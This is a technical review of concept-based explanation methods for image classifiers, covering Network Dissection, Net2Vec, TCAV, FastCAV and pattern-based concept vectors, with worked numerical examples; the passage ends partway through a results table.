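# Concept-based explanations of neural network internal representations

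## Concepts, activation maps and concept vectors

A concept-based explanation of a neural network links something a person can name, such as "car", "striped" or "snow", to a pattern in the network's internal activations. Most of this work concerns networks that process images, because people can point to a concept in a picture and check whether some part of the network responds to it. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, treat anything that natural language can describe as a concept, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours and properties of a whole scene, such as "sunny". A concept need not be one of the network's output classes. For example, some part of a network that sorts photographs into airfields, kitchens and ski resorts may respond to airplanes, even though the network has no output for "airplane".

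Researchers became interested in concepts because they were dissatisfied with heatmaps, which colour the pixels of one image by how much each contributed to the network's output. Suppose a network labels a photograph "ski resort" and the heatmap highlights the hillside. The heatmap shows that the hillside mattered, but not whether the network responded to the snow, the colour white, the trees or the outline of the mountain. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the difference between where a network looks and what it is looking for.

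Heatmaps also have technical faults. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite evidence that some gradient-based heatmaps may stay the same after an experimenter replaces the network's weights with random ones, and that simple changes to the data can mislead such methods without changing the prediction. Better heatmaps might fix these faults, but Poeta and colleagues think a deeper problem would remain, because important pixels may mean little to a non-expert.

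### From activation map to concept mask

A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers. Each convolutional layer contains feature detectors, known as channels or filters, and each channel applies its own small operation at every position of a grid laid over the image. The layer's output for one image is its activation map, a grid of H rows and W columns with C numbers at each position, one per channel. The last convolutional layer has 256 channels in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 512 in the later VGG-16. The VGG-16 layer's grid has 14 by 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a patch of the image rather than a single pixel.

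The C numbers at one position are the coordinates of a point in a space with C axes, the layer's feature space. A concept vector is a list of C weights, one for each axis, and so picks out a direction in that space. To apply it, one multiplies each channel by its weight and adds up the results at every position. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, write the operation as

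$$P(v;x) = p\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{C} v_k \, f(x)_k\Big)$$

where $f(x)_k$ is the grid of values that channel $k$ gives for image $x$, $v_k$ is the weight of that channel, and $p$ enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Pixels whose value passes a threshold form the predicted concept mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, first squeeze the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and then cut at one half, which comes to the same thing as cutting the sum itself at zero.

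A layer with two channels and a 2 × 2 grid of positions illustrates the arithmetic. In this example, the weights are 2 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The negative weight makes activity in channel 2 count against the concept. Both channels are active at the bottom left, but channel 1 outweighs channel 2 there. If enlarging the grid copies each value into its own quarter of the image, the predicted mask is the left half of the image.

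Now suppose a person's hand-drawn outline of the concept covers the left half and the bottom right quarter. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area they cover together. Here the masks share two quarters and together cover three, so the IoU is 2/3. IoU ranges from 0 for masks that do not overlap to 1 for identical masks.

IoU falls both when a mask covers too little and when it covers too much, while simpler scores often miss one of the two. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary pet detector and six images, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The detector is active on the dogs and the cat. If the score is the share of active images that show the concept, "animal" does as well as "pet". If it is the share of concept images on which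 the detector is active, "dog" and "cat" do as well as "pet". IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog", 0.5 to "animal" and 0.33 to "cat". The paper also tests 18 scores by removing half of a concept's labels at random and by adding extra ones. A sound score should drop in both cases. Only five did, including IoU, and Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a score is reliable.

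### Labels, discovery and scope

Methods differ in the labels a person must supply. A pixel label outlines the concept within the image, so methods with pixel labels can compare masks as above. An image label records only that the concept occurs somewhere in the picture. It takes much less work to make, and for some concepts, such as "sunny", an outline would make no sense. With image labels, one can average each channel over the grid to get a single number per channel, which loses the information about where the concept lies. In the small example, both channels average 1/2, so the same weights give 2 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2 for the picture as a whole.

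In supervised methods, the user chooses a concept and collects examples of it. These methods can test whether a layer carries information about pedestrians, for example, but they cannot find concepts that nobody thought to test. Unsupervised methods group the activations or break them into recurring components, and a person then identifies what each group has in common. Poeta and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that forms a cluster of green birds. The drawback, as Lee and colleagues point out, is that some groups may not match anything a person can name.

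Explanations also differ in scope, with local ones covering a single image and global ones covering the model as a whole. Heatmaps are local. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) classes a link between a concept and a layer's channels as global because it is meant to hold for any image the network might receive. A concept vector can also give a local explanation, as when Mikriukov and colleagues fit one to a single image.

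### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) was one of the first methods to match concepts with a network's internal representations on a large scale. It treated each channel as if it were a detector for one concept and measured how well it detected that concept. The images came from Broden, a collection built from five existing datasets, with labels for 1,197 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while the others mark the concept's pixels.

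The scoring requires no training. For each channel, Bau and colleagues ran all the images through the network and found the value that the channel exceeded at only 0.5 percent of positions. They enlarged the channel's grid to image size, marked the pixels above that value, and compared the result with the mask of every concept in Broden. For each concept, they computed a single IoU by dividing the total intersection over all relevant images by the total union. A channel counted as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04. If several concepts passed, they named the channel after the one with the highest score. They measured a layer's interpretability by the number of different concepts its channels were named after.

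A cut-off of 0.04 looks very lenient, partly because the method limits how high scores can be. A channel's mask covers only about half a percent of all pixels, so a concept that fills 5 percent of them can score at most about 0.1, even if every marked pixel falls on it. A channel with a low score can also be a useful detector. Bau and colleagues (2020) found a channel in VGG-16 whose IoU with airplanes was just 0.09. A simple threshold on that channel's strongest activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a separate dataset with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The network had been trained to recognise scenes, without any labels for airplanes.

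Human raters gave the 2017 results moderate support. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that they judged 194 of the 256 channels interpretable in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes: 114 for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. Raters accepted the automatic labels for these channels 71 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for labels written by people. The first layer had 57 interpretable channels, 55 of them for colour or texture, and raters accepted the automatic labels there only 37 percent of the time. Deeper architectures had more distinct detectors, and networks that learned to recognise scenes had more than networks that learned to recognise objects.

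Bau and colleagues tested whether individual channels match concepts better than arbitrary directions in feature space do. They randomly rotated the feature space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 channels. The number of distinct concept detectors fell by 80 percent, even though such a rotation destroys no information and a later layer can undo it exactly. Training had evidently favoured the channels themselves over arbitrary mixtures of them.

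### Why single channels were not enough

The rotation experiment compares channels with *random* mixtures of channels. A mixture chosen to suit a particular concept may still do better than any single channel, and Fong and Vedaldi found that it usually does. They reasoned that at least some concepts must share channels, because a layer has a few hundred channels and a complex scene may require many more concepts than that. They then compared the best single channel for each concept with a weighted combination of all the channels in the layer. On the 682 Broden concepts for which they had pixel labels, the combination did at least as well for 91.6 percent of concepts in AlexNet's first convolutional layer and 75.7 percent in its last. Many of the exceptions were concepts with few examples or very small objects, which make the weights hard to fit.

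Scores computed over a whole dataset also hid how inconsistently single channels detect a concept. Fong and Vedaldi found that for many individual images containing the concept, the best channel had an IoU of zero, often because its activation never reached the threshold. The few images on which a channel is most active, which researchers like to display, therefore make it look more reliable than it is. Several channels can also detect the same concept, as Bau and colleagues found for "airplane" and "head" in VGG-16.

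Conversely, one channel may respond to several concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. Sometimes the concepts have an obvious common element. Fong and Vedaldi describe an AlexNet channel that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which could be given the single label "animal torso". A channel can also be given a compound description. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, report that formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" match channels with a higher IoU than single words do.

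In other cases, no single name covers everything a channel responds to. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To check whether the two might share a less obvious visual feature, they measured how much each channel of the preceding layer contributed to the response in each case. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.47, just under the 0.5 threshold below which they treat concepts as distinct.

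Hesse and colleagues obtained better evidence by splitting such channels in two and cutting from each half the connections that mainly served the other concept. On average, the new channels reached 114 and 125 percent of the original activation for their own concept and dropped slightly below zero for the other, so the original channel had been combining two largely separate signals. They suggest that the network may encode concepts along directions that do not coincide with its channels, or that it may pack more concepts into a layer than the layer has channels, which is easiest for concepts that seldom appear together, such as clocks and cauliflowers.

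Newer architectures show the same pattern. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a many-to-many relation between features and visual concepts in a ResNet and in a vision transformer, a type of network that does most of its processing without convolutional layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats it as established that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

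A single channel is a special case of a concept vector, with one weight set to 1 and all the others to 0. When all the weights can vary, a concept vector can combine many channels, and the same channel can contribute to many concepts. Net2Vec and TCAV, a method that works from image labels, both adopted this more general form in 2018.

Researchers have since taken six views on how to represent a concept. One is that a single direction in feature space is enough. Another is that this direction should follow the change in activations that the concept causes, even when a different direction would separate the examples better. Some researchers represent a concept as a region or a subspace, and some fit a vector to each image before combining any. Others discover concepts from the network's activations, or group explanations by what drove the prediction. They disagree mainly about how much information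 averaging loses, whether a vector stays stable when the data, the random seed or the layer changes, and whether the network uses what the vector represents.

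## The view that one direction represents a concept

Researchers who take this view fit one global concept vector for each concept and layer, using all the labelled examples. A vector for "dog" in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has only 256 numbers, and anyone can reuse it on new photographs without further labels. The vector for "cat" lies in the same space, so the angle between the two indicates how similarly the layer encodes dogs and cats.

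A weighted sum is also easier to interpret than a more flexible classifier, which could detect dogs by combining features that the network never combined. A weighted sum only adds up the layer's activations, so if it detects dogs well, that is mostly because of what the layer has computed. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe an explanation as a translation between two vector spaces, one with axes for pixels and activations and one with axes for human concepts. They use only linear translations and accept that these will fail for some inputs and miss some concepts.

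### Fitting a vector to concept masks

Net2Vec, the method of Fong and Vedaldi, needs pixel labels. It keeps Network Dissection's threshold $T_k$ for each channel $k$. Fong and Vedaldi replaced the channel's grid with ones where it passes that threshold and zeros elsewhere, so a channel that barely passes counts as much as one that is very active. The predicted mask for image $x$ is

$$M(x;w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \, I\big(A_k(x) > T_k\big)\Big)$$

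where $A_k(x)$ is the grid of channel $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At a position where no channel passes its threshold, the sum is 0 and the sigmoid is exactly one half, so the position stays outside the mask.

Training then adjusts the weights to minimise a loss over the $N$ training images that contain the concept:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\text{pixels}} \Big[\alpha\, M c + (1-\alpha)(1-M)(1-c)\Big]$$

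Here $c$ is 1 on the concept's pixels and 0 on the background, and $\alpha$ is the average share of background in these images. Suppose an image has four pixels and the concept occupies one of them, so that $\alpha$ is 3/4. In a perfect mask, the concept pixel contributes 3/4 to the sum and each of the three background pixels contributes 1/4, for a total of 1.5. An empty mask and a mask that covers the whole image each score only 0.75. Without the weights, the empty mask would look like a good solution because it is right on three of the four pixels, and this is a serious risk for small objects.

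The minus sign matters because the sum grows as the masks agree more. With the sign, the perfect mask has a loss of −1.5, while a mask that marks only the three background pixels has a loss of 0. Mikriukov and colleagues print the same loss without the minus sign when they adapt it to single images. This is almost certainly a misprint, because minimising the printed version would produce the reverse of the concept mask, with an IoU of zero, whereas their vectors reach average IoUs between 0.55 and 0.70 in every tested layer of two of their networks, YOLOv5 and MobileNetV3, when training starts from zero weights.

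Fong and Vedaldi call this loss a binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, but it lacks the logarithms of the standard formula. One confident mistake can add any amount to the standard loss, but without the logarithms no pixel can add more than its weight in the loss. Mikriukov and colleagues point out that removing the logarithms also makes the loss non-convex, so training can settle on weights that are not the best available.

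A second version of Net2Vec uses image labels. It learns one weight for each channel's average activation, plus a constant, and samples images with and without the concept equally often. In AlexNet, this version did at least as well as the best single channel for 85 to 90 percent of the 1,189 concepts tested, depending on the layer. In the last convolutional layer, it did worse for 133 concepts, 103 of which appeared in at most 20 training images.

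Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* that combining channels improved IoU by up to 0.4 and accuracy by up to 0.5. When they ranked images by how strongly each activated the best single channel for "train", the first picture of a train came 27th. Most of the top images showed trains or similar objects, such as buses, when they used the fitted weights instead. In networks trained without human labels, combining channels produced scores five to six times those of single channels, compared with two to four times in networks trained with labels. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more channels.

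### How many channels a concept needs

A vector with 256 weights is hard to interpret, so Fong and Vedaldi also tested shorter ones. They kept only the channels with the largest weights, positive or negative, and fitted new weights for those. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, masks were best with 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, adding more channels made the masks worse because training became less stable. Detecting whether a concept occurred anywhere in the image took about 50 channels for most kinds of concept and about 15 for scenes.

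These averages hide differences between concepts. Masks for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as channels were added, while those for "bird" and "cow" peaked early and then declined slightly. Mikriukov and colleagues later used both the 16-channel and full versions as baselines for vectors fitted to single images.

The short vectors also connect this view with the earlier search for single detectors. Channels that detected a concept well on their own tended to receive the larger positive weights for 82 percent of concepts in the last layer, but for only 47 percent in the first.

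### Comparing and adding vectors

Fong and Vedaldi scaled the vectors to length 1 and found each concept's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) when the vectors were fitted to masks, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) when they were fitted to image labels. This is probably because a classifier of whole images can use anything that tends to appear in the same picture as a dog, while one fitted to masks has to separate the dog from its surroundings. The image-label vectors also grouped animals by setting, with sheep, cows and horses apart from cats and dogs.

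Subtracting vectors gave some recognisable results. "Grass" minus "green" was close to other kinds of ground that are not green, and "tree" minus "wood" was close to plants and flowers. Mikriukov and colleagues summarise the finding as "tree ≈ wood + green", but Fong and Vedaldi do not report that equation. In their results, the nearest concept to "tree" minus "wood" is "plant", with a similarity of 0.36, and "green" is fifth, with 0.25. Two random directions in a 256-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero, so 0.25 is probably more than chance. But it is far below the 0.81 between "dog" and "cat", so the arithmetic is better read as a loose association.

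Vectors from different networks have different axes, so they cannot be compared directly. Fong and Vedaldi instead computed the similarity between every pair of 501 concepts within each network and compared the resulting tables. They made similar tables from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and Word2Vec, which derives word vectors from text. The tables from image-label vectors were closer to the WordNet and Word2Vec tables than those from mask vectors were.

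### TCAV, from example images to a score

A good mask shows that a layer carries information about a concept, but later layers may not use it. Kim and colleagues designed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to measure whether a concept affects the score of a particular class.

To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a user collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, then records the network's activations at one layer for both sets. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

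Kim and colleagues give every channel at every position its own axis, so their vectors are much longer than Net2Vec's. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) count 100,352 axes for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid. Stripes at the top left therefore activate different axes from stripes at the bottom right.

The next step uses new images, all of them zebras. For each one, Kim and colleagues calculate how the zebra score would change if the layer's activations moved a very small distance along the CAV. This is the directional derivative

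$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations, $v$ is the CAV, and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for "zebra" before the scores become probabilities. The gradient $\nabla h$ lists how much the score would change per unit of each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is above zero.

For example, take a layer with only two axes and a CAV for "striped" of (0.6, 0.8).

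| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra score | Directional derivative | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | no |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | yes |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so image 1 counts no more than image 2, although the same small step would raise image 1's zebra score ten times as much. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that stripes account for three quarters of the decision. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the sizes of the derivatives, and *α-TCAV* (2026) does so by replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, partly to make the score vary less.

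The gradients in the example differ between images because the rest of a real network is not linear. If it were, all zebra images would have the same gradient and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

A classifier will produce a vector even when the "concept" is a random set of photographs. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random images, and compute a TCAV score for each fit. They discard the concept unless a two-sided t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5, using a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. Because the test is two-sided, a concept can also pass with a score well below 0.5, which would mean that it usually counts against the class.

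Users can replace the random photographs with examples of related concepts. Vectors for brown hair and black hair are often similar, because both mostly distinguish hair from everything else. A classifier trained to separate brown hair from black hair gives a *relative* CAV, which represents the difference between them. Kim and colleagues used relative vectors in many of their experiments, for instance to compare stripes with dots and meshes.

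### What Kim and colleagues found

They first checked whether the vectors matched their names. Among pictures of stripes, a vector for "CEO" ranked three pinstripe pictures highest, perhaps because executives wear suits. Among pictures of neckties, a vector for "model women" ranked those worn by women highest. These rankings suggest that a vector reflects whatever the example images have in common, including associations the user did not intend.

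Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, two widely used image classifiers. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The concept "female" mattered for aprons, although neither network had been trained to recognise gender. "Arms" was the most important concept for dumbbells, and 30 search-engine images per concept were enough to show this. In one GoogLeNet layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the significance test.

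None of these results could show that TCAV was right, since nobody knew what the networks relied on. Kim and colleagues therefore set up an experiment in which they could estimate this. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. For each network, they replaced the correct caption with a random word at a different rate. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that still recognised cabs must have been using the picture.

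For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, they relied on it more as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely.

Heatmaps of the same networks were much less helpful. Kim and colleagues showed them to 50 online workers, who rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. The workers identified the more important of the two only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The comparison with TCAV is somewhat uneven because the workers did not also interpret TCAV scores. The caption experiment is still better evidence for TCAV than the fire engine and zebra examples, though it covers only three classes.

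In their last application, Kim and colleagues used TCAV on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often misgraded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2), and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight.

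### Faster vectors and recent uses

Fitting hundreds of classifiers per concept is slow in a large network. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the classifier with an average. Their method, FastCAV, computes the mean activation of the concept images and the mean of all images, concept and random together, and takes the direction from the overall mean to the concept mean. If the two sets are equally large, this is the direction of

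$$\mu_{c} - \mu_{r}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the concept images and $\mu_r$ the mean of the random ones. With means of (3, 5) and (0, 1), for instance, the difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives the vector (0.6, 0.8) from the TCAV example.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also worked out when this shortcut gives the same direction as the usual classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each set. The activations of both sets have to be normally distributed and vary equally in all directions around their means. Nearly all the examples also have to influence the position of the SVM's boundary, which is common when there are far more axes than images. Schmalwasser and colleagues call these assumptions strong. When activations vary more in some directions than in others, the two methods can disagree,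 and the direction that separates the sets best may differ from the one in which the concept shifts the activations.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs on eight networks, using 60 concept images from Broden and 60 random images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In practice, the two methods produced similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90 in the seven networks where the SVMs finished within four days. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average. In one vision transformer, it took 1.1 seconds per vector and had an accuracy of 0.82, while the SVM took 50.5 seconds and had an accuracy of 0.81. The SVM was more accurate in only one network, where it scored 0.93 and FastCAV scored 0.90. On chest X-rays, the accuracies were 0.72 for FastCAV and 0.71 for the SVM.

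This speed made it practical to track concept vectors during training. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and, after each pass through the training data, fitted vectors for textures in four parts of the network against 100 random sets, for a total of 400 vectors per texture. With SVMs, which averaged 135 seconds per vector in this architecture, one texture would have taken 15 hours per pass. They found that the concept vectors became more accurate as the network did, and that both accuracies jumped whenever the learning rate dropped.

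Differences of means have since appeared in other methods. *ConEx* (2026) uses them to build heatmaps for particular concepts, with examples of other concepts instead of random images. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) describes two further variants. Visual-TCAV averages each channel over the grid before computing the means, which removes the dependence on position. It also measures the size of a concept's influence. LG-CAV derives vectors from written descriptions using CLIP, a model that relates images to text, so users don't have to collect example images. The paper also tests whether generated images can replace real ones as examples of a concept.

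Researchers also use CAVs to look for misleading cues. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the concept is a confounder, a feature that happens to accompany the correct answer in the training data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) suggests concepts such as "necrosis" and "glandular pattern" for TCAV, but finds that the use of TCAV in pathology is still largely confined to research.

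### What a single direction assumes

All these methods assume *linear separability*, meaning that a flat boundary can divide activations with the concept from activations without it. That is, some vector $v$ and number $b$ make $v \cdot a + b$ positive for every activation $a$ with the concept and negative for every activation without it. Real data satisfy this only approximately. FastCAV's average accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 across the eight networks. Fong and Vedaldi named linearity as the main limitation of their approach and recommended looking for nonlinear alternatives.

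The assumption becomes a problem when a classifier fails and someone concludes that the network has not learned the concept. Suppose that, on one axis, distant cars have an activation of 1, nearby cars 5 and everything else 3. The network distinguishes cars from everything else, but no single cut-off separates the two groups. If half the cars are distant, cars and non-cars both average 3, so the difference of means fails too. The classifier may still succeed by using other axes, and large layers have many.

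Having many axes creates the opposite risk. In a space with 100,000 axes, a flat boundary can separate almost any 120 images into any two groups, so high accuracy on the images used for fitting proves very little. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on separate images partly for this reason and partly to find out in which layers a concept becomes detectable.

Another assumption is that one direction can represent the whole concept. A global vector treats distant cars, nearby cars and parked cars seen from behind as the same thing, and Mikriukov and colleagues warn that training it on as few as 50 to 100 images can average out the smaller variants. The direction also depends on what the user contrasts the concept with, as the relative vectors for hair colour show. If most of the striped examples are animals, the vector for "striped" will also partly represent animals, and *ICON decomposition*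 (2026) warns that a concept's score then includes contributions from correlated concepts.

Finally, each vector belongs to one layer, because the next layer has different axes. The choice of layer can therefore change the conclusion. In the ResNet-50 that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained, vectors in the first of the four parts detected "wave" better than any other texture when the whole of training is taken into account. "Wave" ranked second in the next part and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. Kim and colleagues found that a concept's influence also depended on the layer in GoogLeNet. Stripes influenced the zebra score in early layers, while the influence of a racial concept on "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output.

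## The view that the direction should follow the concept's signal

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that when a classifier and a difference of means give different vectors, the classifier's is often the wrong one to use. A classifier can separate concept images from other images better by cancelling variation unrelated to the concept, so its weights reflect that variation as well as the concept. Researchers who hold this view want the vector to follow the signal direction, the direction in which activations change when the concept is present.

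### Predicting the label or predicting the activations

Let each row of a matrix $A$ hold a layer's activations for one image, and let the list $t$ hold the labels, 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest. Ridge regression, one of several linear methods for fitting a CAV, finds a separating direction by solving

$$\min_{v,\,b}\ \lVert t - A v - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The activations are the input and the label is what the regression predicts. Pahde and colleagues swap the two:

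$$\min_{v,\,b}\ \lVert A - t\,v^{\top} - b \rVert^2$$

Now the label predicts the activations, with one constant in $b$ for each axis. This amounts to a separate small regression for every axis, so the weight on one axis cannot compensate for variation on another. The solution is

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

where $a$ stands for the activations. Pahde and colleagues call this vector a pattern-based CAV. The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers had found that classifier weights mix the signal of interest with unrelated variation.

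For yes-or-no labels the formula becomes very simple. Let $p$ be the share of images with the concept, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ the mean activations with and without it. The covariance is then $p(1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ and the variance of the labels is $p(1-p)$, which leaves

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

FastCAV uses this direction for speed, whereas Pahde and colleagues chose it because they consider it more accurate. In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) use it in object detectors alongside a classifier's CAV and Net2Vec. They average over image positions first, so all three vectors have one weight per channel.

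### How the two directions come apart

Suppose a layer has two channels and the concept raises the first by 1 on average, so the signal direction is (1, 0). In both groups of images, each channel has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. For example, both channels might respond to bright skin, but only the first also responds to a timestamp printed on the photograph.

If the activations follow a normal distribution, the best linear separator is the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference of means:

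$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

This direction is about 39 degrees away from the signal. The timestamp does not affect the second channel, but that channel shows how much of the first channel's activity is due to bright skin. Subtracting 0.8 times the second channel from the first removes most of the variation caused by bright skin and makes the timestamp easier to detect.

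| Direction | Difference between group means | Standard deviation within a group | Correctly classified, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Separating (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |

The separating direction is the better detector, but reading it as a description of the concept would wrongly suggest that timestamps reduce activity in the second channel.

In TCAV, this leads to a wrong conclusion about the network. Suppose a class score depends only on the second channel and its gradient is (0, 1) for every image. Adding a timestamp leaves the score unchanged, and the directional derivative along the signal is correctly 0. Along the separating direction, scaled to length 1, the derivative is −0.62. Because it is negative for every image, the TCAV score is 0, which would suggest that timestamps always count against the class. Pahde and colleagues ran a similar two-dimensional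 experiment with a concept that could not affect the score, rotating the unrelated variation through a range of angles. The measured sensitivity stayed at zero for the signal vector but depended on the angle for an SVM's vector.

They also prove that this tendency is general. If two weight vectors give the same average output for each group, logistic regression favors the one whose outputs vary less. The same holds for an SVM with enough images, under a condition on the lengths of the two vectors.

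Differences in scale cause a separate problem. If one channel's values become ten times larger, the concept's effect on that channel also becomes ten times larger, but unpenalised logistic regression divides the channel's weight by ten to keep the same output. A signal and a weight vector that were both (1, 1) become (10, 1) and (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart. Rescaling the channels before fitting reduces the problem. Pahde and colleagues found that, in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, rescaling brought the classifier's vectors closer to the true direction, but the signal vector was still closer.

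### Tests against a known direction

Checking whether a vector is correct requires knowing how the concept actually changes the activations. Pahde and colleagues made this possible by planting concepts in three datasets. They added timestamps to 1 percent of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. In a set of hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, they brightened 20 percent of the images in one group. The third dataset contained computer-generated birds in ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part to recognise the class.

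They could then make two versions of the same image, one with the concept and one without. For the birds, they removed the concept by replacing the defining part with another. The difference between the two versions' activations is the true direction for that image. Alignment is the cosine similarity between a concept vector and the true direction, averaged over all images. They measured separability by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher along the vector than a random image without it.

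The signal vectors aligned better with the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, while the SVM's vectors generally separated the images better. The largest weights in the signal vector for timestamps belonged to channels that respond to timestamps, while several of the SVM's largest weights belonged to channels that respond to other things.

The alignment result is less surprising than it looks, because the ground truth is close to what the signal method computes. If an experimenter adds a concept to randomly chosen images, the difference between the group means approaches the average of the paired differences as the number of images grows. A more informative test is whether the vectors work better in practice.

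In the bird experiment, the correct TCAV result was partly known because each class depended on its defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the score lay from 0.5, the value for no consistent influence. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the signal vectors reached the maximum distance of 0.5, but the classifiers' vectors did not. In ResNet-18, every method reached the maximum. Maps of the sensitivity at each image position suggest why the classifiers did worse. There, for some wings in VGG-16, negative values scattered over irrelevant positions outweighed the positive values on the wing itself. However, a score of 0, which has the wrong sign, would also reach the maximum distance. All the tested concepts mattered, so the experiment could not show whether a method would find influence where there was none.

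### Correcting shortcuts

Pahde and colleagues then used the vectors to make networks stop relying on the planted artefacts. Their method, RR-ClArC, continues training with an added penalty, the square of the directional derivative along the artefact's vector. If the vector points in the wrong direction, the penalty suppresses the network's sensitivity to something other than the artefact. The table gives accuracies in percent. The middle three columns are for test images that all contain the artefact, and "best classifier" is the highest result among four linear methods. The last column shows accuracy on clean images before and after correction with the signal vector.

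| Network and artefact | Uncorrected | Best classifier | Signal vector | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, timestamp | 28 | 37 | 69 | 82 → 80 |
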